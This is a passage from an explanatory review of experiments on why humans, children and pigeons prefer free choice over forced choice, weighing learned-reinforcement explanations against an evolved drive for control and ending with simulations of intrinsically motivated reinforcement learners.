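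The preference was also steady within blocks. Participants favoured the free route as soon as they could choose it, though they had never made that choice during practice. In the medium and certain blocks, the share of free choices then stayed level through the test, which lasted at least 48 trials. If curiosity had driven the preference, the share would have fallen. In the low block, where every image had even odds of a reward, the share started lower and rose to match the others. Munuera and colleagues suggest that participants hadn't worked out these odds by the end of practice and spent the first test trials sampling all three images.

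A taste for variety that a person never acts on is harder to rule out. Participants in the certain block may have liked being able to pick the worthless image even though they didn't pick it. But adults in a later experiment preferred the free route just as much when the computer varied its picks on the forced route, which made that route the more varied one.

In their follow-up experiment, Munuera and colleagues measured how strong the preference was by raising the forced image's chance of reward from block to block, while the free images stayed at 0.75 and 0.25. The last column shows how much chance of reward a participant gave up by taking the free route and picking the better image.

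| Forced image pays | Better free image pays | Free route picked | Cost of each free pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 68% | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | 49% | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 39% | 0.20 |

In the last block, participants would have earned the most symbols by never taking the free route, yet 32 of the 36 took it at least sometimes. The group took it on 39% of picks, each time lowering the chance of a symbol by 0.20, and so gave up about 8% of the symbols it could have earned. The group was estimated to be indifferent between the routes when the forced route's odds were 0.88, which is 17% above the odds on the better free image. The share of free picks had already fallen to 49% when the forced route's odds were 0.85, so odds 13% higher may have been enough to offset the preference. These are group figures, and many individuals were well above or below them.

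Misjudging the rewards can't explain why participants accepted this loss to choose freely. After each block, the researchers asked them how often each image paid. Participants overestimated low odds and underestimated high ones, to about the same extent on both routes. They thought the worse free image paid about 35% of the time, when it actually paid 25%, but even 35% was far too low to make the free route look better.

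### Paying to keep a decision

The euro symbols had no fixed cash value, but other researchers have used real money to test what people will pay to choose. In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) analysed data from 50 people who chose between pairs of shapes. In gain rounds, the right shape won £10 and the wrong one won nothing. In loss rounds, the right shape cost nothing and the wrong one cost £10. The outcomes were random, so participants were right half the time whatever rule they thought they had found.

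After 120 rounds of this, participants could hand each decision to a computer advisor, whose success rate and fee appeared on the screen. An advisor that was right 90% of the time and charged £2 would bring in about £7 per gain round, while participants could expect £5 from their own picks. The advisor was the better choice on half of the trials, but participants delegated on only 29% of them overall. They failed to delegate almost half of the decisions that they should have, and wrongly delegated only about 5% of the rest.

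On average, participants in the gain rounds were equally likely to delegate or choose for themselves when an advisor was worth £8.15. They were therefore giving up £3.15 to keep the decision, an amount researchers call a control premium. In the loss rounds the premium was £4.18. Participants delegated about as rarely in loss rounds as in gain rounds, although Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had considered that people might hand over decisions that could lose them money, to avoid regretting a wrong pick.

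Overconfidence could produce the same result, because people who believe they can spot the winning shape have good reason to keep the decision. The researchers asked participants how often they thought they had picked correctly, and the average answer was 57%, while the true rate was 50%. Replacing the true rate with each person's own estimate lowered the premium to £2.50 for gains and £3.53 for losses. By this measure, overconfidence explains about a fifth of the premium in gain rounds and less in loss rounds.

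The correction may be too small. Participants saw the two shapes before deciding whether to delegate, so they could keep the decisions they had strong hunches about, and their average confidence over all trials would understate their confidence in those. Some may also have disliked paying a fee or relying on an algorithm, and this experiment cannot distinguish them from people who liked deciding for themselves. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that participants knew they were losing money, because they estimated fairly accurately how often they had delegated well. But someone can know their overall score without knowing that most of their errors came from delegating too rarely.

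Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), in *The Control Premium*, measured participants' confidence on each question before they knew how it would be used. Each participant was going to take a quiz of ten logic questions, and a partner was going to take a quiz of ten different ones. Participants saw each question from both quizzes for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that the person taking that quiz would answer it correctly. To encourage honest estimates, the computer could draw one question and a random probability. If the participant's estimate was higher than that probability, they won $20 only when the question was answered correctly. Otherwise, they entered a lottery with that probability of winning $20. Overstating the chance of a correct answer could therefore mean missing out on a lottery with better odds.

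Participants then made ten bets, each a choice between $20 if they got one of their own questions right and $20 if their partner got one of theirs right. The screen showed participants their own earlier estimates but not the questions, so they had less chance to form new hunches. People with accurate beliefs who wanted only money would have bet on themselves half the time, but participants did so 59.9% of the time. Owens and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the excess to overconfidence. They attribute the rest to the control premium, because those bets went against participants' own beliefs.

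According to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, the figures are higher in the version published in 2014. Participants bet on themselves 64.9% of the time, while their beliefs justified doing so 56.4% of the time, so overconfidence accounts for less than half of the excess. In both versions, the premium is 8% to 15% of expected earnings. A study that ignored overconfidence would still overstate the wish for control.

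People may also bet on themselves because they know more about their own abilities than about a stranger's, and dislike unknown odds. In some sessions, Owens and colleagues told participants how confident the partner was, how well the partner had done on an earlier quiz and how many earlier participants had got the question right. They found little sign that this information reduced the premium.

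Unlike the children, these participants didn't get any more options for their money, because they had to answer the quiz whichever way they bet. Paying only made their earnings depend on their own answers.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The intrinsic value of decision rights*, let people keep or give up the right to make a decision in an organisation, and found that they valued this right beyond the earnings it brought. But the decisions also affected other people's outcomes, so some participants may have enjoyed having power over others. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023), in *Intrinsic Preferences for Autonomy*, point out that the experiment did not isolate the wish to decide for oneself. In a related 2013 experiment, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening found that people kept authority even when it cost them money, and explained this mainly by a dislike of being overruled.

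Freundt and colleagues tested 1,395 people online in an experiment designed to exclude the effects of skill, other people's outcomes and option value. Each person first made ten choices between two lotteries, one fixed and one that the computer kept adjusting, until the researchers could estimate a pair the person liked equally well. They then measured how much the person would pay to pick between two such lotteries rather than have someone else pick. A person who likes both lotteries equally gains nothing by picking, and skill can't help, so neither option value nor overconfidence should matter.

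On average, participants would pay 4% to 5% of what the lotteries were worth to them. The lotteries never matched exactly, so choosing between them had a little real option value, but the researchers estimate this at under 1% for people who answered consistently. It was larger for people who answered inconsistently, but still too small to explain what they would pay. This is the most careful evidence that some adults value deciding for its own sake at that moment, though the amount is much smaller than the premiums in the delegation experiments.

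### People who would rather not choose

Participants varied widely. In the online experiments, 54.4% would pay something to pick for themselves, 18.8% would pay nothing, and 26.5% would pay to have someone else pick. If people had no preference and answered with some error, about as many would have paid to avoid picking as to pick. Twice as many would pay to pick, so people do like choice on average. Error probably accounts for some of the 26.5%, though, so the true share of people who dislike choosing may be smaller. When Freundt and colleagues repeated the test with university students in a laboratory, 47% would pay to pick.

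Owens and colleagues found a similar spread. More than 80% of their participants behaved as if they had a fixed limit, betting on themselves unless it cost more than a certain amount. The most common limit was zero, meaning no control premium. More than a quarter had a positive limit, and some others would give up money to bet on their partner. A minority may therefore account for much of the average premium.

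In the first euro experiment, 41 of the 58 adults took the free route on more than half of their trials. Differences between people seem fairly stable. When 36 people completed two blocks with equal rewards, their shares of free picks in the two blocks correlated at 0.54.

Fear of making a mistake explains some of the avoidance, as with the 28% of participants in the euro experiment who were put off by the worse free image. It doesn't explain well why some people paid to have someone else pick between two lotteries they liked equally, since neither pick could be wrong. They may have disliked the effort of deciding, or feared blaming themselves if the lottery lost. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues likewise expect people to value delegation when they find choosing unpleasant or don't want to be responsible for the outcome.

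Effort may also explain the results of an experiment that Karsina, Thompson and Rodriguez published in 2011, which Ackerlund Brandt describes. Eleven undergraduates played a number game with two routes. On one, students selected three numbers out of eight and put them in order. On the other, the computer selected the numbers and students only ordered them. Students won about half the time on either route. Before the researchers began training them to prefer the free choice, four students strongly preferred the computer's numbers and three had no preference. Selecting the numbers took more work for the same odds, and students could still choose the order when the computer selected them.

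The number of options also matters. Kim and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues, who found that larger selections made rewards less effective for preschoolers, and Reed and colleagues, who found that larger selections made choosing less attractive to adults. They also cite research in which people with autism preferred larger selections. The children in Tiger and colleagues' experiments liked having a choice more as the number of sweets on the plate increased to 16.

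These results are compatible if large selections cause trouble because people have to compare the items. A child offered sixteen identical sweets can take any of them without comparing. When the items differ, each extra one adds a comparison and another chance to regret the choice. Kim and colleagues suspect that people are put off more easily when choosing among tasks than among treats, because the tasks themselves can be unpleasant. In the studies they reviewed, researchers most often offered two options when the choice was about schoolwork and five when it was about rewards.

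## The view that the preference was learned from choices that paid

People differ in how much they like having a choice, perhaps because choosing has brought better results for some of them than for others. Outside the laboratory, people usually do better when they can choose. A child who picks a snack, a book or a game more often gets one that suits the moment than a child whose parent picks, because tastes change from day to day and parents can't see those changes. On this view, people learn from thousands of such episodes that having a choice leads to better things, and it becomes a conditioned reinforcer, as money does.

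A participant who sees two coloured squares in an experiment has already learned from everyday choices that were rewarded. The free square leads to a pair of images that resembles the menus and toy shelves of ordinary life, so the pair takes on some of their value, even though the experimenter has made sure that it brings no extra reward. The participant need not expect extra reward from the pair, since a cached value doesn't include the reasons behind it.

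This explanation relies on a kind of learning that psychologists already accept, so it needs no special drive. It fits the findings that adults favoured the free route the first time they could pick it and that children liked larger plates of identical sweets. It also fits the finding that people paid to choose between two equally good lotteries, because a learned value has no time to fade in a one-off decision.

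If people learn the preference from choices that turned out well, those who have had fewer such choices should have a weaker preference. Ackerlund Brandt describes an experiment by Smith, Iwata and Shore (1995) in which adults with intellectual disabilities worked about equally hard for food whether or not they could pick it. The researchers suggested that these adults had made too few choices, or too few that turned out well, to learn the preference. But the experiment offered one condition at a time, a method that tends to hide the preference in everyone. Ackerlund Brandt's own sample supports the prediction only weakly. Six of the 15 children under four were indifferent to picking their own sweet, compared with four of the 15 older children.

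### When a means becomes an end

In 1937 the American psychologist Gordon Allport argued for the broader idea that a motive can outlive the need that first produced it, which he called functional autonomy. A sailor who went to sea for a living may long for the sea after retiring, and a miser goes on hoarding money he will never spend. If liking a choice works this way, people first valued choices for what they led to and now value them for their own sake.

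It is hard to tell from a single decision whether an animal or person values choice for itself or has only learned that choosing tends to bring rewards. With a cached value, which is stored from past experience, they pick the free option without working out what it will bring, so they seem to value choice for itself. The difference appears only over time, because more experience can correct a cached value, whereas someone who values choice for itself no longer does so because of the rewards it brings.

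If both routes give equal rewards for a very long time, a preference that rests on a cached value should drift towards 50%, while one that has become terminal should level off somewhere above 50%. A terminal preference should also return after a period in which choosing was less rewarding, as soon as the rewards are equal again. A preference that rests on a cached value should not recover in this way, because equal rewards can only make the values of the two routes equal.

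Working harder for a choice is weaker evidence against this view. In a 1998 experiment by Thompson and colleagues, which Ackerlund Brandt reviews, a participant could press one switch for soda or another for the same soda with a choice of straw or cup. He kept pressing the second switch even as the researchers raised the number of presses it required. This shows that he valued the choice a lot, but a large value learned from past rewards would have the same effect.

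### Why a learned preference should fade

Psychologists call the fading of a learned response, once the reward that taught it stops, extinction. The learning rule gives its speed. Take again the learner for whom having a choice is worth an extra 0.25 that the laboratory doesn't pay. With a learning rate of a, the extra value left after n visits to the free route is:

extra value = 0.25 × (1 − a)^n

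At a learning rate of 0.1, the extra value falls to about 0.03 after 20 visits. Under a common rule for modelling choice, the logarithm of the odds of picking a route rises in proportion to its extra value. If an extra 0.25 produces the 64% that Munuera and colleagues found with their euro symbols, then under this rule an extra 0.03 produces about 52%, which few experiments could distinguish from indifference.

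| Learning rate | Extra value after 20 visits | After 100 visits | After 500 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.030 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.204 | 0.092 | 0.002 |
| 0.001 | 0.245 | 0.226 | 0.152 |

Most participants in the euro experiment practised each route 48 times before they could pick one. At a learning rate of 0.1, the extra value would have fallen below 0.002 before the test began, yet the preference was there from the start and stayed level in the blocks with unequal free images. Only a rate close to 0.001 would make the decline too small to notice. Participants learned within about a dozen trials which image was certain to pay, so they would have needed one learning rate for images and another, perhaps a hundred times lower, for the value of having a choice.

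One defence of the learned view is that new stimuli restore the effect of the general expectation. When several cues are present, the Rescorla–Wagner rule adds up their values and uses a single prediction error to correct all of them. Suppose the general expectation about choice is worth an extra 0.25 and changes at a rate of 0.001, while the coloured square starts at 0 and changes at a rate of 0.1. Together they predict too much reward, so the square's value soon falls to almost −0.25, which cancels the general expectation without removing it. After 20 visits the total is again about 0.03, but the general value is still about 0.248. A new square would start at 0, so the preference would return at nearly full strength.

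The preference would then be high whenever the stimuli change and fall as the subject gets used to them. In Ackerlund Brandt's study, for example, a boy named Ezra returned from a break from equal rewards and, for four sessions, touched the stack that offered a choice much more often than the other. He then treated the two alike. But the monkeys that Perdue and colleagues tested showed the opposite pattern, since their preference appeared only after hundreds of blocks with the same icons.

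Another defence is that an hour in a laboratory is short compared with a lifetime. If someone weights every experience equally and has made N past choices that were each worth an extra 0.25, the extra value falls to 0.25 × N / (N + n) after n choices that bring nothing extra. With 10,000 past choices, 100 more reduce it only to about 0.248, so no experiment so far would have lasted long enough to show the decline. Choices outside the laboratory also continue to bring extra rewards between sessions. But by the same reasoning, if a hundred trials can't wear the preference down, a few dozen shouldn't build it up, and researchers have tested this directly.

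Finally, the preference may no longer depend on outcomes, which is Allport's idea. This predicts the steady preferences well, but it removes the part of the theory that could be tested. Unless the theory specifies when a learned value stops responding to outcomes, it can explain either result by calling a preference merely learned if it fades and autonomous if it lasts.

### Teaching students to prefer a choice

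Karsina, Thompson and Rodriguez (2011), in *Effects of a History of Differential Reinforcement on Preference for Choice*, used the number game in which students either selected their own numbers or only put the computer's numbers in order. As Ackerlund Brandt describes the procedure, the program presented one route or the other in 32 exposure trials, and students then picked the route themselves in eight trials. Of the 11 students, the seven who didn't prefer to select their own numbers went on to training.

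During training, the researchers rewarded students more often on exposure trials in which they selected their own numbers. All seven students then strongly preferred to select their own numbers. When the researchers made the rewards equal again, five kept the preference.

This is the clearest demonstration that when choosing brings more reward, people can develop a preference for it that lasts after the extra reward ends. At a learning rate of 0.001, even 32 trials would move a value only 3% of the way to its new level. The students therefore learned fast, and according to the table above they should also have forgotten fast. One reason they didn't may be that a student who almost always selects the numbers rarely tries the other route, and may not notice that it has become just as good. This can't explain the result of the euro experiment, because participants practised both routes.

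Karsina and colleagues then tried the reverse, rewarding the route with the computer's numbers more. None of the students they retrained came to prefer it. If reward alone determined preference, training should work in both directions. Students were able to prefer the computer's numbers, since four of the seven had strongly preferred them at the start. Ackerlund Brandt notes that the reverse training always came second, so the earlier training may have interfered with it.

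Students may also have kept selecting because they believed it improved their odds. In *Some determinants of choice within a computer-based game of chance*, Karsina (2010) reports that six participants preferred to select numbers when the odds were equal, and that they described selecting as having "better odds of winning". A lifetime of rewarded choices is a plausible source for such a belief, but it makes the preference instrumental, because these participants chose to select in the mistaken belief that it would help them win.

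Karsina, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of Differential Reinforcement and Rules With Feedback on Preference for Choice*, examined the beliefs of six adults playing the same game. Preferences followed what participants said about the odds more closely than the odds themselves, but they most closely followed the number of wins each route had brought during a session. Someone who goes by the number of wins rather than the win rate will rarely correct a preference, because the route they choose more often also brings more wins. For example, if half of all trials win and someone takes the free route on 30 of 40 trials, the free route will bring about 15 wins and the forced route about 5.

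That gives the learned view another way to explain a steady preference without assuming that choice is valued for its own sake. This explanation is harder to apply to the euro experiment, in which participants misjudged the odds about equally on both routes.

In the review by Kim and colleagues, 79% of participants preferred a choice, but that figure partly reflects training of this kind. The review was meant to count preferences as they stood before any attempt to change them. However, it lists all seven of the students from 2011 as preferring choice, none of whom did beforehand, and eight of the 11 children in Ackerlund Brandt's second study, where only four did beforehand. With the earlier figures, the total falls from 103 of 131 participants to 92, or 70%.

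### Teaching children to prefer a choice, or not to

Ackerlund Brandt's second study included 11 of the 30 children from the first, four who had preferred to pick their own sweet and seven who had been indifferent. In 25 training sessions of 15 trials each, one stack of cards led to a plate of eight different foods that the child liked, and the other to two identical pieces of a food the child liked little. Some children got the better plate from the stack that let them pick, while others got it from the stack where the experimenter picked, so they got worse food when they chose for themselves. After the training, both plates again held five pieces of the child's favourite food.

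During training, all the children touched the stack with the better food on about 14 of 15 trials. The table shows how often they chose for themselves before and after training. Jody and Carrie appear twice because they went through both kinds of training.

| Child | Who picked from the better plate in training | Own picks per 15 trials, before | Own picks per 15 trials, after |
|---|---|---|---|
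| Lucy | Child | 8.1 | 13.6 |
| Jody | Child | 6.9 | 10.3 |
| Carrie | Child | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Cate | Child | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| Valerie | Child | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Claire | Experimenter | 13.2 | 13.0 |
| Larra | Experimenter | 11.6 | 13.1 |
| Cole | Experimenter | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Kelly | Experimenter | 8.1 | 12.8 |
| Elle | Experimenter | 7.7 | 10.8 |
| Jody, second training | Experimenter | 10.3 | 11.7 |
| Carrie, second training | Experimenter | 9.7 | 11.2 |

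The table leaves out Ezra, the eighth child for whom choosing brought worse rewards, because his behaviour changed midway through the second test. None of the eight came to prefer having the experimenter choose. Kelly and Elle, who had been indifferent, shifted strongly towards choosing for themselves after 25 sessions in which choosing had brought them food they hardly liked.

A simple cached value can't explain this. The children rarely touched the worse stack during training, but each session began with a practice trial on every stack, so they experienced the poor outcome of their own choices at least 25 times. At a learning rate of 0.1, 25 trials close 93% of the gap between the old and new values. The cached value of choosing for themselves should therefore have been low when the test began, and then risen slowly to equal that of the alternative.

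Claire's choices come closest to a terminal preference. She picked for herself on about 13 of 15 trials before training and on fewer than one during it, then went straight back to 13. But the children may not have learned anything about choosing in those sessions, because they could see the food behind each stack. By the Rescorla–Wagner rule, if a plate already predicts the treat, there is no prediction error from which a child could learn about the drawing of the pointing hand. That would explain why Claire returned to her earlier choices once the plates were equal.

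That would leave the children's preferences where they started, though, and Kelly's and Elle's didn't stay there. Ackerlund Brandt suggests that the children had tired of the experimenter's picks or had missed making their own. *Psychological Reactance and the Dynamics of Preference in Children* offers some support. Over 60 to 75 days, its researchers repeatedly showed three children certain items and took them away, and all three came to like those items more. But the two situations match only loosely, because Ackerlund Brandt's children were free to choose at any time and passed up the choice for better food.

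Practice is a simpler explanation. Children's own picks increased in 10 of the 12 rows of the table, regardless of which plate had been better. In the first study, four children began to prefer picking for themselves only after trying both stacks for a while, and Kelly and Elle may have done the same a little later. Chance could also have contributed, because the children who entered the second study as indifferent would include some whose first scores were unusually low. The study had no comparison group that spent 25 sessions with equal plates, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the unequal rewards.

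For four children whose preference hadn't changed reliably with training, Ackerlund Brandt tried shorter blocks of training, testing them after every five sessions. Larra, for whom the experimenter's pick brought better rewards, now picked for herself 8.2 times per session, down from 13.1, though the figure rose with each test. Cate, for whom her own pick brought better rewards, picked for herself ten times, up from 7.4. Cole's and Valerie's choices did not shift in the direction of their training. For Larra and Cate, training seems to have had an effect that a long run of equal rewards had hidden or worn away.

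Later work by Tiger's group found much more consistent effects. Drifke, Tiger and Gifford (2018), in *Shifting preferences for choice-making opportunities through histories of differential reinforcer quality*, gave five preschoolers sessions in which either the choice route or the no-choice route led to more food or food they liked better. Once the food was identical again, the children preferred whichever route had recently been better, and the effect replicated. Drifke's (2017) dissertation from the same research, *The Development of Preference for or Against Choice-making Opportunities*, varied the amount of food, its quality and how soon it came, and changed the children's preference at every attempt. The review by Kim and colleagues includes a further experiment that changed two children's preferences by making one route deliver food sooner.

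The children in these studies learned to prefer having no choice, unlike Karsina's students and Ackerlund Brandt's children. The test schedule may account for part of the difference. Drifke used short probes with identical food, which can detect an effect before equal rewards eliminate it. Larra's lower scores in the interspersed tests are consistent with that. If so, the children learned a fairly short-lived expectation about particular worksheets in a few sessions, and the learned view needs something more durable to explain a lasting preference.

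### Pigeons that preferred what they had not had lately

In *Effects of experience on preference between forced and free choice*, Ono varied which kind of choice pigeons had recently met. Before the test, some birds met only single keys on both routes, so every choice was forced. Others met only pairs of keys, so every choice was free, and a third group met both kinds in different sessions. In the first experiment, where every trial ended with food, the birds then chose between a forced and a free route, and their preference quickly shifted to whichever kind they hadn't met recently.

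Birds that had received food only from free choices moved towards the forced choice. If food had made free choices attractive, these birds should have preferred them. In a second experiment, with food on only half the trials, the same shifts appeared, but not at the start of the test sessions. Ono concluded that recent experience mattered more than whether a choice was free or forced.

The same attraction to whatever has been absent could explain why Kelly and Elle wanted to choose for themselves after weeks of letting the experimenter choose. But it would have pushed the children in Drifke's study away from the route they had been using most, and they came to prefer that route. The rewards were equal on both routes in Ono's pre-training and very unequal in Drifke's, so a difference in reward may outweigh novelty.

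Novelty can't explain the preference for free choice. In Catania's experiments the birds had free and forced choices side by side for months, so neither was new, yet they still preferred free choice. But if an experimenter trains an animal on one kind of route and then tests it on both, that order will partly determine which it prefers.

### Choosing before and after experience

Shoval, Karsh and Eitam (2022), in *Choosing to choose or not*, tried to separate the preferences people already have when they start an experiment from what they gain by choosing during it. Students opened one box from each of 100 pairs on a screen. In 50 pairs they picked the box themselves, and in the other 50 a green frame marked the box they had to open. The boxes gave 1, 3 or 5 points, in the same sequence in both conditions. The students then said whether they wanted to pick the boxes themselves in a final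 part or let the computer pick, but the final part never took place.

Of 163 students in two experiments, 83% wanted to pick. Shoval and colleagues then described the task to 254 people who had not yet done it, most of them online, and 72% wanted to pick. Among the 199 who believed the boxes would really appear, 73% wanted to pick, a significantly smaller share than among the students with experience (p = 0.02).

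The 73% fits the learned view, because people who have never seen the boxes can rely only on past experience. The higher figure after experience with the boxes does not fit simple caching. At a learning rate of 0.1, fifty choices that were rewarded no more than the computer's picks should have cut a learned extra value of 0.25 to about 0.001, and fewer people should have wanted to choose. Shoval and colleagues conclude that people find choosing rewarding while they do it.

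The comparison isn't quite fair to the learned view, because the two groups came from different experiments and people weren't assigned to them at random. Among the 55 who heard about the task in the laboratory, 76% wanted to pick, which is closer to 83%. People also couldn't answer that they were indifferent. In a related experiment that allowed this answer, 17 of 44 students said they were indifferent, 23 wanted to pick and four preferred the computer. The indifferent students had still picked for themselves on 69% of the trials before the question.

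Students enjoyed the task more when they picked, and those who enjoyed it much more were more likely to want to pick again, while their estimates of the points they had won made no difference. Shoval and colleagues take this as evidence against a preference based on outcomes. The result is evidence against a belief that choosing wins more points, but a cached value doesn't require that belief. If having a choice has become a conditioned reinforcer, it should be pleasant in itself.

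In another experiment, students had to remember the points from the previous trial. Of the 80 who picked as they liked, 66% wanted to pick in the final part, compared with 45% of the 38 whom the researchers had told to pick at random. Shoval and colleagues argue that a preference stored over a lifetime should not depend on what people are asked to do with a few boxes. However, the evidence that the memory task lowered the preference comes from comparing these students with students in other experiments. The effect of random picking was found within a single experiment, but it is easy to fit to the learned view. In ordinary life, choices bring rewards when people use them to get what they want, and picking at random does not resemble those choices.

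The final experiment also fits this view. Each box contained a number that students had to check against a sum, and it made no difference which number they got. Eleven of the 21 students wanted to pick, no more than expected by chance. An expectation learned from rewarded choices should be weak when no outcome could be better than another. But with 21 students the estimate is rough, and a true figure of 75% would still fall within the margin of error.

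### Whether history made the preference

The training experiments show that past rewards from choosing can strengthen a preference for having a choice and, in Drifke's work, weaken or reverse it. The learned view requires this effect, but the effect doesn't show that the preference was learned in the first place, because experience can also change an unlearned preference. Babies like sweetness without having learned to, for example, yet people can learn to avoid a sweet food that once made them ill.

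Better evidence would come from subjects who had never benefited from choosing, lacked the preference, and later acquired it. Karsina's seven students are the nearest case, but they were adults who had been making ordinary choices for some twenty years. If such a history produces the preference, they should have had it when the study began. A defender of the learned view can reply that selecting three numbers was more work than ordering them, which may have cancelled a modest liking for choice.

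Laboratory pigeons have probably had few choices that brought them more food, so a preference learned from such choices should be weak in them. A 2026 experiment, *The freedom to choose may be an artifact of a preference*, tested 11 pigeons with keys that each produced food half the time, so choosing freely did not improve their chance of food. Three birds preferred the free route, seven were roughly indifferent and one preferred the forced route. This weak result fits the learning view, but it would also be expected if pigeons had hardly any preference for choice and the three birds liked a particular key.

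It has been easier to train people towards choice than away from it. When choosing brought more reward, all seven of Karsina's students and three of Ackerlund Brandt's five children moved towards it. When the forced option brought more reward, only Drifke's children came to prefer it, and none of Karsina's students or Ackerlund Brandt's eight children did. The order of training and the visible plates may explain some of this difference. A long history of good choices could explain the rest, since a few sessions favouring choice would add to what people already expect, while a few sessions against it would have to overcome that expectation. But a learner born with a bias towards choice would show the same asymmetry without that history.

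## The view that a drive for control has evolved

Several psychologists have proposed an inborn bias of this kind. Most describe it as a need for control and see choosing as one way people and animals satisfy it.

The idea grew out of dissatisfaction with Clark Hull's drive theory, which was influential in the 1940s. Hull held that animals act to reduce bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, and that anything else becomes attractive only by association with meeting those needs. Deci and Ryan (2000), in *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits*, point out that this did not explain exploring, playing and handling objects well. White (1959), in *Motivation reconsidered*, proposed an additional motive, effectance, a propensity to have an effect on the environment as well as to get things from it. He thought it operated in humans and other mammals between bouts of hunger and other urgent needs,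 and that its immediate aim was the pleasure of being effective. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) trace a similar idea to Robert Woodworth, who wrote in 1918 of the "pleasure of being a cause".

Deci and Ryan's self-determination theory treats effectance as an innate psychological need, which they call competence, alongside relatedness (connection to other people) and autonomy. They define autonomy as acting willingly and in line with one's own values, so a person can be autonomous without having many options, for example when following a rule they agree with. They identify a need by the harm that follows when it isn't met, just as we know plants need water because they wither without it. That test is about well-being, so passing it doesn't show that people will pick a free choice over an equally good forced one.

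The theory makes no clear prediction about people who have had few choices. Deci and Ryan see an unusually strong desire for control as compensation for unmet needs, so such people might want choices more, whereas the learned view predicts a weaker preference. But Deci and Ryan also write that people whose psychological needs go unmet often stop trying to satisfy them directly, which would fit a weaker preference too.

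In *Born to Choose*, Leotti, Iyengar and Ochsner (2010) argue that animals and people prefer free choices because choosing is how they exercise control, and that the desire for control is "not something we acquire through learning". They accept that experience and culture can change how much someone values a particular choice. They also propose that when a choice turns out well, the outcome reinforces the act of choosing as well as the option picked. The view that the preference is learned relies on the same process, so the two views differ mainly over whether any preference exists before that learning begins.

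### The evolutionary argument

According to this view, over many generations, animals that could influence events and keep their options open usually got more food and escaped more dangers. Each animal could in principle learn this for itself, but only by spending time in situations with and without options, and being without options can be dangerous. An animal cornered in a place with only one exit, for example, may not survive. If individuals differed in how rewarding they found control, and the difference was heritable, those who found it more rewarding would on average have left more offspring. Their descendants would then find control rewarding without having to learn its value, even in a laboratory where it brings nothing extra.

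The snack example gives a rough estimate of how much an animal could gain by inheriting a preference for choice. Being able to choose between two snacks was worth 0.75 on average, and being tied to one was worth 0.5. An animal that doesn't yet know this and takes each route half the time averages 0.625, which is 0.125 less than if it always took the route with a choice. If it needs 20 encounters to learn, it loses 2.5 in total. That is about 7% of what it could have gotten in 50 encounters, but only 0.3% of what it could have gotten in 1,000.

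Selection for an inherited preference is strongest when useful choices are rare or mistakes do serious harm. This is in tension with the learned view, which assumes that people make thousands of rewarded choices. The more such choices there are, the easier the preference is to learn and the less there is to gain from inheriting it. But a trait that gives even a small advantage can spread through a large population over many generations, so the preference could still have evolved.

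Evolution could also have built in the preference in two ways, which predict different behaviour. It could have given situations with options a high starting value. Experience would then correct that value as it corrects any other, and the preference would fade in the laboratory at the same rate as a learned one. Or it could have made having a choice rewarding every time. If each free choice adds a fixed reward b, and both routes otherwise pay r, the cached values settle at:

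free route: r + b  
forced route: r

The gap stays at b however long the experiment lasts. The steady preference in the euro experiment fits a lasting reward much better than a starting value. Based on the odds at which its participants became indifferent, b would be worth about 0.13 of a symbol.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, make the same distinction for artificial learners. They also argue that exploration, unlike a conditioned reinforcer, stays rewarding without being paired again with another reward. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before eating, and monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window. Children also explore very soon after birth, before they have had much time to associate exploring with food or comfort. This is a good argument about exploration, but researchers have not shown the same for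 free choice.

### Simulated creatures with built-in rewards

Selection acts on survival and reproduction, but it could also make other things rewarding if finding them rewarding helps a creature reproduce. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested this idea by simulating creatures that learn from reward. They kept fitness, which stands in for reproductive success, separate from the reward function, the rule that determines which situations a creature finds rewarding. They tried thousands of reward functions, each in many simulated worlds, and recorded which produced the highest fitness.

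Each world was a grid of 36 squares divided into four rooms. In one experiment, food was in one corner and water in another, and the creature had to learn where they were. Its fitness rose by one for each time step when it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty creature could not eat. The researchers compared 3,240 reward functions that assigned values to the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

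The best reward function slightly penalised thirst, even though thirst did not directly affect fitness. Every other function that beat the best one based only on hunger also penalised thirst. But when the penalty was too large, the creatures drank so often that they did not eat enough.

In the other experiment, food was in two boxes placed in randomly chosen corners. The creature had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. Each open box had a 0.1 probability of closing at each step. The researchers compared 54,000 reward functions based on hunger and on whether the boxes were open. In one version, creatures lived for 10,000 steps and the boxes contained food throughout. In the other, they lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes contained food only in the second half.

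In both versions, the best reward function gave a hungry creature more reward when a box was half-open than in most other hungry states. The creatures that had to wait for food therefore spent the first half of their lives opening boxes, and began eating efficiently as soon as food appeared. Creatures rewarded only for eating had to learn about the boxes after the food arrived. A high starting value might have worn away with experience during the 10,000 steps without food, so a lasting reward is more useful here.

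The 2010 paper added a creature that hunted worms at the ends of three corridors. When it ate a worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors, where the creature could not see it without going there. The creature planned its route using a model of the world that wrongly assumed its current observations were all it needed to know. The researchers varied how much reward the creature received for eating and for doing things it had not done recently.

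| Reward function | Average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the creature moved at random | 60.5 |
| Eating, plus actions not taken recently | 408.7 |

Creatures rewarded only for eating usually got stuck, because their model kept predicting food where they had found it before. The added reward made them search all the corridors. Singh and colleagues conclude that these added rewards make up for a learner's limitations, such as a short life or a poor model of the world. A good learner with unlimited time in a stable world would do just as well with a reward based only on fitness.

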